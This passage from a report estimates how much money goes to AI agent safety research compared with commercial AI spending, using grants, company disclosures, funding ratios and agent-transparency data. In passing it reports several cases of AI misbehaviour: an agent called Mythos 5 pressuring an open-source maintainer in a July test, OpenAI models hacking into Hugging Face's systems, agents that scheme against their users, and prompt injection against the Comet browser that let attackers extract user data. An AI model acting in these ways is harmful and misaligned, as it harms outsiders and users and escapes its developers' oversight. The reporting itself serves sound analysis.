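The clearest case of foundation money for agent safety is a June 2026 call for proposals. Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, jointly offered up to $10 million for research on how large groups of agents behave and how to test and oversee them (Google DeepMind, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026).

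Manifund reports two sizes of award, up to $300,000 and from $300,000 to $1 million, for projects lasting one or two years. The whole call would pay for ten projects at $1 million each, or about 33 at $300,000 each. Applications closed in August, and the funders expected to announce the winners in autumn 2026 but had not named any by 1 November. Schmidt Sciences was also late with decisions on two other safety calls, which it had promised for the summer.

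Google DeepMind's announcement links the call to two larger efforts, Schmidt's AI Agents programme and ARIA's Scaling Trust programme, but gives no budget for either. Scaling Trust is about how agents can coordinate across digital and physical systems. DSIT's table doesn't list it separately from ARIA's £220 million budget for 2026/27, which covers research on many subjects, most of them unrelated to agents.

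The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research on cooperation among AI systems, which is close to the definition of multi-agent safety. Manifund's table doesn't include the foundation. Macroscopic lists the same subject among its interests, so part of its $100 million probably also counts as agent safety funding.

When it was still called Open Philanthropy, Coefficient put about $25 million into benchmarks for agents, which are standard tests of how well an agent can do realistic tasks. Safety researchers use these tests to judge what an agent could do if it went wrong, and developers can use them to find out what to improve, so the money helped both safety research and commercial development.

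Two larger sums aimed at the risks of agents come from outside the foundations, and neither is a plain research grant. In October 2026 Nvidia pledged British researchers computing resources worth $50 million a year for five years (CNA, *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*). One year of the pledge is worth five times the whole multi-agent call. But the donation is computing time, valued by Nvidia itself, whereas researchers might have spent much of $50 million in cash on salaries.

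Part of the donation will support AI development as well as safety work. Nvidia names three university groups that will receive a share, including one at University College London that is exploring new open-source designs for AI systems. Most of the computing time is for the wider safety and security community. The suppliers and commercial terms are still to be agreed.

The other sum is £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which the UK government announced in the same Budget, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The unit's job is to investigate and respond to incidents in which agents go rogue, which is closer to emergency response than to research. Its investigations could still produce some of the best evidence on how agents fail in ordinary use, which the July 2026 test could not provide.

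### A low and a high estimate of the agent share

Searching for the word "agent" would miss, for instance, the Corrigibility Research Fund, which pays for research on AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off. In its first round, the fund gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants.

A better sample comes from the AI Safety Fund, which leading AI companies and several philanthropists set up in 2023. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that shared more than $5 million in 2025. Five of the 11 titles mention agents or multi-agent systems. One of these projects is developing a monitor for agents that scheme against their users, and another tests whether agents could carry out tasks that lead to large-scale harm. The fund had asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of agents,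 so its support for agent research extended well beyond the one call that named agents.

The low estimate of S is $10 million, the amount of the multi-agent call. It counts only money that a foundation or government has set aside for agent safety research by name, with a known amount for 2026. Some of the $10 million comes from Google, and researchers will spend only about $5 million a year if every project runs for two years. But the estimate leaves out Scaling Trust, Schmidt's AI Agents programme and the Cooperative AI Foundation's other grants. It also excludes Nvidia's computing time, which comes from a company, and the Agentic Security Unit, which responds to incidents.

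The high estimate treats all technical safety research as agent safety research, because the same models run as chatbots and as agents. It uses commitments instead of spending, since the figures for start-up investment also record money when investors provide it and not when the companies spend it. The steps are:

1. Start with the $1,852 million in Manifund's table.
2. Subtract $188 million, which is three-quarters of the OpenAI Foundation's share, on the assumption that it divides its resilience money equally among its four subjects. Subtract another $50 million for possible double counting. This leaves $1,614 million.
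3. Keep the part that pays for technical research. Coefficient's September post names four recent AI grants worth $308 million in total, and $230 million of that went to two technical research groups, Resolution and Redwood. Applying the same 75 per cent to the whole field gives about $1,210 million.
4. Add $78 million for the UK AI Security Institute (£60 million) and $10 million for CAISI. The result is about $1.3 billion.

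The third step is the weakest, because Coefficient chose those four grants to highlight its most ambitious bets, and smaller grants more often pay for training, events and policy work. For example, over 60 per cent of the money BlueDot has given out helps people change careers. If only half of the foundations' money goes to technical research, the high estimate falls to about $0.9 billion. Including AI Forge and governments other than the British and American ones would raise the estimate, but probably not by enough to make up the difference.

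The two estimates differ by a factor of 130. If the AI Safety Fund's share of five projects in 11 is applied to the high estimate, the result is about $600 million, but 11 titles are too few for a precise figure. The low estimate of $10 million is more informative for research on how agents behave in groups, because little general safety research deals with that problem. It is far too low for research on the conduct of a single agent, such as Mythos 5 in the July test, because it includes no money from Redwood or the UK AI Security Institute, and much of their work bears directly on such cases.

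## How much safety work does the AI industry pay for itself?

AI companies employ their own safety teams, run their own tests and buy security products. Their budgets are so large that a small share could rival everything the foundations give. But no frontier developer seems to publish its safety spending in dollars. The closest figure is one Anthropic released in September 2026, given as a percentage of computing power.

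### What frontier developers disclose

Anthropic didn't disclose how much it had spent on safety research in the draft prospectus it filed confidentially in June 2026, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, although a company that wants to sell shares to the public has to set out its costs. It did tell investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for money, skilled researchers and computing power. Its operating expenses in 2025, which include safety spending, were $12.65 billion, of which $7.33 billion went to computing power and infrastructure, as The Business Times reports in *Surging revenue, widening losses and a sweeping AI vision*.

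Anthropic filed the public version of its IPO prospectus on 26 October. It had spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. In the prospectus, Anthropic also commits $200 million to work with governments on studying how AI changes economies and society, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. This commitment is not safety spending, because such research does not test whether an agent respects its limits.

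In a sample week in July, about 6 per cent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, as Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12 per cent. The 6 per cent figure comes from Anthropic's blog post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which describes how the company tracks its own research. Anthropic tracks how it divides its compute partly because compute is among the easiest inputs to AI research for outsiders to verify, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

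News reports have already repeated these percentages without their context. BusinessToday's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’* gives the first as 6 per cent of Anthropic's computing power, which would include the compute used to answer customers' requests. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the 6 to 12 per cent as going to "safety monitoring", which is only one kind of safety work.

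If research accounts for between a quarter and three-quarters of Anthropic's compute bill, its safety research used roughly $134 million to $403 million of compute in the first half of 2026, or about $270 million to $800 million a year. The high estimate for funding from all foundations and governments was $1.3 billion. Anthropic's safety compute alone, excluding salaries, might equal between a fifth and three-fifths of that amount.

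This estimate uses data from a single week, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety. According to Soni, Anthropic calls its figures conservative because when compute advanced safety and capability equally, it counted that compute as capability work. Research on making an agent follow instructions more reliably could easily be counted this way, since it makes the agent both safer and easier to sell. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies log every computing job so that auditors can check how the compute was classified.

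Safety frameworks and system cards don't normally give the cost of safety work, so they can't show how much OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta spend on it. A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them, and a system card reports the tests on a particular model or agent. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that those three companies and Anthropic had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+.

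### Promises of compute and money

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety in July 2023. It set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and said it would use 20 per cent of the compute it had secured to date for this work over four years. The promise didn't cover compute secured later, so if OpenAI's total grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2 per cent of it.

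The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes struggled for compute. Citing people familiar with the team, Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had never delivered the 20 per cent and had repeatedly turned down requests for chips. OpenAI hadn't published a schedule, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was on track.

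The company heads' statements of September 2026 were even less specific. Within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development, putting safety ahead of growth "even at a cost" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The reported statements did not commit any sum of money or share of compute. The company heads also disagreed about how to slow down. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, whose essay on the need to "pace the frontier" appeared that day, asked for government regulation, while OpenAI's Sam Altman argued that companies would pace themselves, according to Ghaffary.

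On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord. It calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor and an independent board committee, as Infosecurity Magazine reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). It sets no minimum budget for any of the four measures.

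The agreement may not have added anything to safety budgets. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that every signatory already had all four measures in place. AI Central is hostile to the labs and sees their safety campaign as a way to burden smaller competitors, but the agreement's wording is so loose that a company could probably comply without hiring anyone.

### The market for agent security

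Companies also pay to protect the agents they run. In May 2026, Gartner forecast that worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity would reach $51.3 billion in 2026, about double the $25.9 billion of 2025, and $86.0 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure is roughly 40 times the high estimate for foundations and governments, so adding it to S would make agent safety look well funded.

Gartner's $51 billion figure for AI cybersecurity should not be treated as spending on agent security. Its published table doesn't define the term, which could cover ordinary security software that uses AI to spot intruders as well as software that guards AI systems. The three start-ups on New Market Pitch's list that specialise in securing agents received $23 million, about half of 1 per cent of the list's total. Broader companies sell agent security too, but with specialists this small, it seems unlikely that the whole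 market is worth $51 billion.

Even spending that clearly protects agents mostly benefits the customer who pays for it. Suppose a bank pays $200,000 a year for a filter that removes hidden instructions from web pages before its agent reads them. The filter makes only that bank's agent safer. The vendor has good reason to keep its collection of known attacks secret, because that is what it sells. If the vendor spends $10,000 of the fee describing a new kind of attack and publishes the result, everyone can defend against that attack. Only that $10,000 is research spending in the sense used for S. A simple test is whether people who didn't pay for the work can use its results.

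Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents protects the company and also produces some public data. According to Soni, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Anthropic screens every action before the agent carries it out. That month it screened more than a billion actions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. The blocking rate is public, but it isn't very useful to other developers unless they also know what the agents were trying to do.

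### What agent developers publish

There is much better evidence on what developers publish about the safety of their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 leading agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. The project, led from the University of Cambridge, succeeds the index of 67 agents that Kolt co-led. It covers fewer agents in more detail and uses different criteria, so differences between the two indexes aren't reliable evidence of a trend.

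The researchers used AI search tools to find 95 candidate agents and compared them with existing lists. To qualify, an agent had to work with little oversight, pursue complex goals, act directly on its surroundings and adapt to new tasks. Among other things, this meant reliably making at least three tool calls on its own. To count as significant, it also needed at least 10,000 searches, a developer worth $1 billion or more, or a developer that belonged to certain AI safety or transparency initiatives. It had to be publicly available, usable without engineering skills and suitable for general tasks, which excluded agents that only write code or analyse contracts. Of the 30 that passed, 12 were chat applications, 13 automated business workflows and five operated browsers or whole devices.

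Seven authors then filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in total, on subjects such as its tools, stop button and safety tests. They relied on public documents, websites and demos, and didn't test the agents' behaviour. Each person handled particular kinds of information across all 30 agents, which made the judgements more consistent, and at least one other person reviewed every entry. Companies had four weeks to send corrections, but only four companies made substantive comments.

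Only four agents had a system card about the agent itself, not just the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. (One of the paper's case studies mentions only two such cards, but its main results and University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* give four.) The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Of the 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 were empty.

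An empty field doesn't prove that nobody did the work. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they found no information, and "None" only when they had confirmed that something didn't exist. HubSpot, for example, which sells agents for marketing and sales, hired a security company to try to break into its agents but didn't publish the methods or results. This safety work may have fixed real problems, but other developers couldn't learn from it.

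The Index also excludes work on the underlying models, where frontier developers probably do much of their safety research. Almost all of the 30 agents run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a small company that builds on Claude benefits from any safety work Anthropic has done on it. The company can't rely on that work alone, because the tools, memory and permissions it adds can create new ways for the agent to fail.

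The Index is therefore a fairly good measure of how much outsiders can learn from companies' safety spending, but a poor measure of the amount spent.

### Why companies might pay too little

Companies with this much money could afford far more safety research. The economic argument that they will do too little of it has four premises:

1. A company pays to prevent harm only while doing so saves or earns it at least as much as it costs.
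2. Part of the harm from its agents falls on people who aren't its customers.
3. Rivals can use part of what its safety research discovers without paying for it.
4. Courts, regulators and public opinion don't make up the difference.

Economists call the second problem an externality, or spillover, and the third a public goods problem. To model both in the earlier notation, let S now be one company's safety spending and λ the share of the benefit that the company itself receives. The company gains λB(S), so it stops spending where λB′(S) = 1. If λ is 0.2, it stops when another dollar would still prevent $5 of harm, so it spends less than S\*, the best amount for society.

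The size of the shortfall depends on how quickly the benefit of the next dollar falls as safety spending rises. If λ is 0.2 and each 1 per cent increase in spending reduces that benefit by 0.5 per cent, the company spends only 4 per cent of S\*. If the benefit falls by 2 per cent instead, the company spends 45 per cent of S\*. Nobody has measured λ or the returns to spending on agent safety, so the argument can support a claim that companies spend too little, but it can't be used to estimate the shortfall.

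Spillovers and public goods together weaken a developer's incentive to fund safety research more than either does alone. Suppose four developers could use a discovery equally, and 80 per cent of the harm it prevents would have fallen on outsiders. The developer that pays for the research receives a quarter of the remaining 20 per cent, or 5 per cent of the benefit, so it would fund the research only if each dollar prevented at least $20 of harm.

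Some AI companies seem to consider more than short-term profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which allows its directors to weigh the public's interest against the shareholders', and its founders will keep 50.1 per cent of the votes on key matters, according to The Indian Express. The newspaper also reports, from the public filing, that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would hold off on going public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts.

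Competition limits how far AI labs can act on good intentions. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a game in which each player does better by pressing ahead, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone stopped. Anthropic tells investors that it needs a steady flow of new models to stay competitive. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, concludes from the public prospectus that the company will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Ten days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic released what it described as its most powerful model yet, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*.

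### How much do markets and courts correct?

Defenders of the industry mostly dispute the fourth premise. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports Amodei's argument that businesses want models they can understand and control, so safety helps to sell them. BusinessToday's *Anthropic’s blockbuster IPO* lists lawsuits, regulation, reputational damage and limits on where a company can sell its models as costs of failure. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that it may have to withdraw or retrain models already in use "at significant expense". Each of these costs raises λ. If they were high enough, companies would spend the right amount on safety without help from donors.

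The argument that companies will pay for safety work themselves is most convincing when the potential victims are their customers. Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, shops and fills in forms for its users. According to Staufer and colleagues, security researchers showed in 2025 that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection and that attackers could extract data from services connected to it. The people at risk were Comet's users, who could switch to another browser, so Perplexity had good reason to deal with the problem. It has published research on defending against such attacks.

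Even here, the market rewards only safety that buyers can see. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of the Comet browser itself and no third-party testing. A shopper comparing AI browsers would have had little information besides news of recent security breaches.

When AI agents harm outsiders, a lot depends on who is harmed. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some of its training when it found that its models had hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a well-known AI company. Hugging Face has lawyers and a large audience, while the maintainer whom Mythos 5 pressured in the July test was in a weaker position. Dealing with malicious code and fake accounts might take a maintainer a few days, which is rarely worth a lawsuit, and the maintainer would have to know whose agent it was to sue.

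It is often hard to find out how much safety work the AI industry pays for. According to the Index, ChatGPT Agent was the only one of 30 agents to sign its web requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where they came from. Six agents were set up to look like ordinary human visitors, and 21 had no documented practice of disclosing that they were AI. Only five, however, had no documented compliance standards, such as the data-security certificates that corporate customers often ask for. This pattern is consistent with the spillover argument that companies supply the safety buyers demand and neglect the kind that mainly helps strangers. It isn't proof, because the certificates have been around much longer than signed agent requests, and the industry may need time to adopt the newer practice.

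Regulators can make companies pay for harm to people who would never sue. AI Central reports that on 30 September 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission revealed an investigation into how OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies disclosed and contained a series of incidents with agents. Reputation may put less pressure on AI companies than on companies in older industries. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, told Huamani and Chan that people tolerate significant AI failures but not commercial airline crashes.

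AI companies have a better record of funding safety knowledge that rivals can use than the theory suggests. In April 2026 Anthropic published the results of a safety research project by nine AI agents working together. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the agents used about $18,000 of compute over 800 cumulative hours and closed 97 per cent of the performance gap on their task, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers working for a week. Competitors could read the results for free, but at $18,000 the project may well have been worth its cost to Anthropic alone, and the results also advertised Claude.

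Companies also have a reason to publish flaws in each other's products. One of the teams that exposed Comet's weaknesses worked for Brave, which makes a competing browser.

Neither motive would lead a company to pay for an expensive study of its own failures. If a developer followed thousands of its agents in ordinary use for a year and published everything that went wrong, the study might cost millions, and competitors could use it to fix the same faults in their own agents. Customers would see a long list of failures from one company and none from the others, and some would conclude the others were safer.

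## How large is the gap when money is compared with money?

The funding ratio, C/S, ranges from under 3:1 to over 70,000:1, depending on which of the earlier figures are used for C and S. The closest to a fair comparison is between research and research inside one company, which gives a ratio of about 16:1.

### The ratio worked through

The table divides several commercial figures by several safety figures. "Foundation giving" means the $1.85 billion that foundations and donor funds expect to give to AI safety of all kinds in 2026.

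| Commercial money | Safety money | Ratio | Do the two sides match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of software with agentic features, $202 billion (2026 forecast) | The multi-agent call, $10 million | About 20,000 to 1 | No: sales across the economy against one round of grants |
| The same $202 billion | Foundation giving, $1.85 billion | 109 to 1 | No: sales against grants, and agents against all AI safety |
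| Capital spending by four technology companies, $725 billion (2026 plans) | Foundation giving, $1.85 billion | About 390 to 1 | Partly: neither side is limited to agents, but some of the $725 billion is unrelated to AI |
| Shares in specialist agent start-ups, $4.7 billion | The multi-agent call, $10 million | About 470 to 1 | Partly: both are narrow counts of agent funding, and both omit the biggest spenders |
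| The same $4.7 billion | Foundation giving, $1.85 billion | 2.5 to 1 | Partly: both are money for organisations to spend, but only one side is limited to agents |
| Money raised by OpenAI and Anthropic, $227 billion (January to September 2026) | Nine months of foundation giving, $1.39 billion | 163 to 1 | Mostly: new money for AI in general, over the same months |

Using software sales gives the largest ratio, but also the hardest to defend, because the $202 billion probably includes the full price of products that merely contain an agent. With the same commercial figure, replacing the $10 million funding call with all foundation giving divides the ratio by about 185.

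The 2.5 to 1 ratio, by contrast, understates the gap. It leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and every large software company, and its safety total includes work that has little to do with agents. The two totals also cover different periods. The start-up total runs from July 2025 to June 2026, and foundations gave much less in 2025 than in 2026. Adding half of each year's giving produces a safety total of about $1.2 billion and raises the ratio to 3.9 to 1.

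The bottom row compares the most similar kinds of funding over the most closely matched periods, though it isn't specific to agents, and investors' money also pays for the developers' own safety teams. The same calculation for 2025 gives a ratio of 164 to 1, as developers of language models raised $93.1 billion and foundations gave about $566 million. Foundations roughly tripled their giving, but the ratio hardly changed because investment grew about as fast.

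A funding ratio is probably most useful for tracking change in this way, as long as the definitions stay fixed. Even then, a single deal can distort the trend. Without OpenAI's $122 billion financing, the 2026 ratio would be 76 to 1.

### Where the quoted ratios come from

People have quoted ratios like these for years, usually about AI as a whole. In February 2017, a commenter in the forum discussion *Couldn’t the money spent on AI safety research be better spend* put funding for AI research at "something like 100 times" the funding for AI safety research, without giving a source. If safety funding was $9 million, as the Centre for Effective Altruism estimated for that year, funding for AI research would have been about $900 million. The commenter argued that it would be odd to put 1 per cent of a project's effort into making sure it does what it should.

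The best-documented ratio is 250 to 1, from *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes, 2024), a guide for donors published by the charity Founders Pledge. It compares the about $25 billion that went into building generative AI systems in 2023 with the about $100 million that philanthropists spent on safety, as Barnes explained in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Tom Barnes on How to Build a Resilient World*.

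Both figures measure money put in during the same year, so this comparison is better than most. But the safety figure counts only philanthropy. Barnes said in the interview that the UK government had committed £100 million to its AI taskforce in 2023. Adding all of that to the safety side would have lowered the ratio to about 110 to 1, but it would also have counted what may be several years of public money in one year.

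The $100 million may also include more than research. Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* recommends funding global resilience, government capacity and coordination between the major players, as well as technical safety research.

The interviewer asked whether the ratio would still be 250 to 1 if the companies' own safety work were included. Barnes guessed that it might be 100 to 1 for the companies' own investment, but also that 10 to 20 per cent of Google DeepMind's staff worked on safety. If spending were proportional to staff numbers, DeepMind's ratio would be between 4 to 1 and 9 to 1. Both guesses can be right only if most other companies did very little safety work, which is roughly what Barnes believed. Neither guess is based on published accounts.

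Both figures behind the 250 to 1 ratio are now out of date. Barnes described safety funding in 2024 as stagnant or even declining, but by 2026 foundations expected to give about 18 times the $100 million used in the original calculation.

Larger estimates of the gap are less well supported. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an appeal for more alignment funding, puts spending on AI capabilities at 1,000 times spending on alignment. In an April 2026 podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Tristan Harris, co-founder of the non-profit Center for Humane Technology, quoted a gap of 2,000 to 1 between money for making AI more powerful and money for making it controllable, aligned or safe. Harris credited the estimate to Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, but didn't give the two amounts or the year. Russell's 2024 talk on how to build safe AI, discussed below,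 contains no such ratio.

Fortune (2026) reported in February that analysts expected capital spending on AI in the United States to exceed $600 billion that year. $600 billion is about 1,060 times the foundations' 2025 giving and 324 times their expected 2026 giving. For the ratio to reach 2,000 to 1, safety spending would have to be $300 million, about half of what foundations gave in 2025. Harris' number could still be right for some other pair of figures, but nobody can check it without knowing which.

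Harris compared the gap to making a car go 2,000 times faster without steering it. This comparison treats a ratio of dollars as a ratio of results. A data centre costs billions, far more than a safety researcher's salary, so spending could be very unequal even if both kinds of work were making good progress. Equal spending also wouldn't guarantee that safety kept up.

### How the choice of figures moves the ratio

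Anthropic's accounts provide three candidates for C from the same six months. In the first half of 2026, the company had revenue of $16.3 billion, spent nearly $9 billion on computing and infrastructure, and reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing*. Foundations give about $930 million in half a year, so the ratio is 18 to 1 for revenue, 10 to 1 for computing and infrastructure, and 87 to 1 for the loss.

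The 87 to 1 ratio would be wrong. About $72.4 billion of the loss reflected the rising value of debt and other agreements that investors can convert into shares, not spending by Anthropic. But someone could easily take the figure from a headline about a company "losing $80 billion on AI" and use it in a funding ratio.

Using revenue as a stand-in for investment would greatly overstate how quickly commercial spending is growing. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives Anthropic's 2025 revenue as $4.6 billion and its operating loss as $8.1 billion, which means costs of about $12.6 billion. In the first half of 2026, the operating loss was $693 million and costs were about $17 billion. Revenue was therefore running at seven times its 2025 rate, and costs at a little under three times.

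Forecasts make the comparison less reliable because forecasters revise them. The estimate of the four technology companies' planned capital spending for 2026 rose from $602 billion to about $725 billion, which raises any ratio built on it by a fifth. Estimates of safety funding, such as the guess of $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, have the same problem on a smaller scale.

Comparing figures that cover different lengths of time can make the gap look much smaller than it is. For example, one year of investment in agent start-ups is only 1.6 times Nirit Weiss-Blatt's multi-year tally of $2.879 billion.

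Leaving out the companies' safety work makes the ratio too high. The earlier estimate for Anthropic's safety computing was $270 million to $800 million a year. Adding it to the high estimate of $1.3 billion from foundations and governments would lower any ratio by between 17 and 38 per cent. This calculation excludes salaries and the safety work of other companies.

The most common mismatch is using figures for all AI in a comparison that is only about agents. Capital spending on data centres includes spending on chatbots, which overstates the commercial side, while foundation giving includes policy work and training programmes, which overstates the safety side. These errors partly cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to be the same size.

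### Research against research

A fairer ratio would compare spending on research to make agents safe with spending on research and development (R&D) to make them more capable. It would exclude marketing, the cost of answering customers' requests, and the price of software that happens to contain an agent.

Frontier developers spend much of their computing budgets on R&D. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) collects estimates that put the share at about three-quarters in 2024 and half in 2025 for OpenAI, and about 60 per cent in 2025 for Anthropic. Gan also calculates from Anthropic's accounts that serving paying customers took up at most 38 per cent of its computing spending in 2025 and at most 27 per cent in the first half of 2026. At least 73 per cent in the first half of 2026 therefore went to research, model development, the company's own use of its models,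 and free users.

Seventy-three per cent of Anthropic's computing bill for the half-year is about $6.5 billion. If all of that went to AI research, and 6 per cent of it to safety, as in the sample week that Anthropic disclosed, safety computing would cost about $780 million a year, near the top of the earlier range. The real amount is probably lower, because some of the 73 per cent must go to free users and internal non-research work.

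The ratio doesn't depend on the size of the bill. If 6 per cent of research computing went to safety, 94 per cent went to other research, a ratio of about 16 to 1. For the research that AI carried out itself, the safety share was 12 per cent and the ratio about 7 to 1. Both ratios compare uses of the same resource. They are much lower than the ratios people usually quote, but they cover only one week in July at one company, which promotes itself as careful about safety.

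In the baseline of Gan's model of an AI lab, 50 per cent of computing goes to capability research and 5 per cent to safety, a ratio of 10 to 1. Gan chose those shares for a hypothetical scenario and did not measure them. Gan also cites a 2024 proposal by Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI R&D budgets should go to safety and ethical use. Under that proposal, the ratio of other R&D spending to spending on safety and ethical use would be at most 2 to 1.

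A figure for the whole industry needs assumptions. Suppose frontier developers together spend $50 billion a year on research, a number invented for illustration, and put 6 per cent of it into safety. That is $3 billion, and foundations and governments add $1.3 billion, for a total of $4.3 billion. The developers' other $47 billion is about 11 times that total. If developers put only 1 per cent into safety, the ratio is about 28 to 1. The result depends heavily on companies' safety shares, which only Anthropic has disclosed in any form.

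The ratio for agents is the ratio for AI in general multiplied by *a*/*b*, where *a* is the share of non-safety AI research that is about agents and *b* is the share of safety research that is. If the two shares are equal, the ratio stays the same. If developers have moved towards agents faster than safety researchers have, so that *a* is 60 per cent and *b* is 40 per cent, a general ratio of 16 to 1 becomes 24 to 1 for agents.

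Neither share is known. The best clue to *b* is the AI Safety Fund's project list, where five of 11 titles mention agents or multi-agent systems. The closest thing to a clue about *a* is Gartner's estimate of how much spending on generative AI models is for agentic work, but that covers spending by customers, not spending on research.

A proper calculation would also need each developer's research budget in dollars, including salaries, and the same figure for companies that build agents on other companies' models. It would need to know how much OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta spend on safety. Grant databases would have to mark which projects concern agents, and record both when funders promise the money and when recipients spend it.

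Even with all of this, someone would have to decide which work counts as safety. Barnes and the interviewer discussed the best-known hard case, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers those people prefer. Researchers conceived it as a way to align models with what people want, but it also made chatbots far more useful and helped companies sell them. Barnes expected research on how models work internally to be useful for both alignment and commercial products.

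A small change in classification has a large effect on the ratio because it moves money from one side to the other. If $94 goes to other research and $6 to safety research, the ratio is about 16 to 1. If an auditor then reclassifies $10 of the other research as safety research, the split becomes $84 to $16 and the ratio falls to about 5 to 1. Gan notes that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research.

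Every reasonable comparison shows that much more money goes into building AI than into making it safe, but these comparisons don't establish the ratio for agents in particular or whether the difference is too large.

### Aviation, nuclear power and medicines

Other dangerous technologies might offer a benchmark. Russell (2024), in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, told a meeting of safety researchers that AI needs to become much more like aviation and nuclear power. Russell wants developers to prove in advance that a system won't cross certain lines, such as copying itself without permission or breaking into other computers, just as makers of medicines and aircraft must prove their products are safe before selling them.

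This is hard to turn into a spending target because these industries don't budget for safety separately. When an aircraft maker bends a wing until it breaks, the test helps make the aircraft safe and is also part of designing the wing. A drug trial can measure whether the medicine works and record its side effects in the same patients.

Suppose a drug company spends $100 million finding a new medicine and $300 million testing it on people, and pays the regulator $4 million to review the results. The ratio of other spending to safety spending is 100 to 1 if only the regulator's fee counts as safety, and about 1 to 3 if the trials count too. A claim that "the drug industry spends such-and-such a share on safety" would therefore be of little use to AI companies without a detailed account of what the share includes.

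The timing of the spending is a more useful comparison. A drug company must complete trials before it can sell a drug, while an AI company can usually release an agent first and study its failures later. This makes the AI company's safety budget easier to cut when a competitor is about to launch a product.

Russell also thinks it is a mistake to treat safety as something researchers add to an AI system after someone else has built it. In a passage quoted in the 2017 forum discussion, he points out that civil engineers don't speak of "building bridges that don't fall down", because not falling down is part of what building a bridge means. A developer that took this advice would design its agents to be safe from the start, and most of the cost would appear in its accounts as ordinary engineering, so its funding ratio could look worse than Anthropic's.

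## What do counts of papers and researchers show?

Papers and people are easier to count than money. A company that keeps its safety budget secret still publishes papers with its researchers' names on them, and many of those researchers describe their jobs on LinkedIn. Outsiders have little other evidence. When Anthropic introduced its compute figures, it conceded that the world can't see what happens inside AI labs.

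Counts of papers and researchers are both incomplete substitutes for funding data. A paper count gives a short theoretical paper the same weight as a project that used millions of dollars of computing, and it misses research that companies don't publish. A headcount leaves out the cost of computing and usually misses people who work on safety only some of the time. It also leaves out research done by AI, such as Anthropic's internal agents.

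### Papers from five companies and six universities

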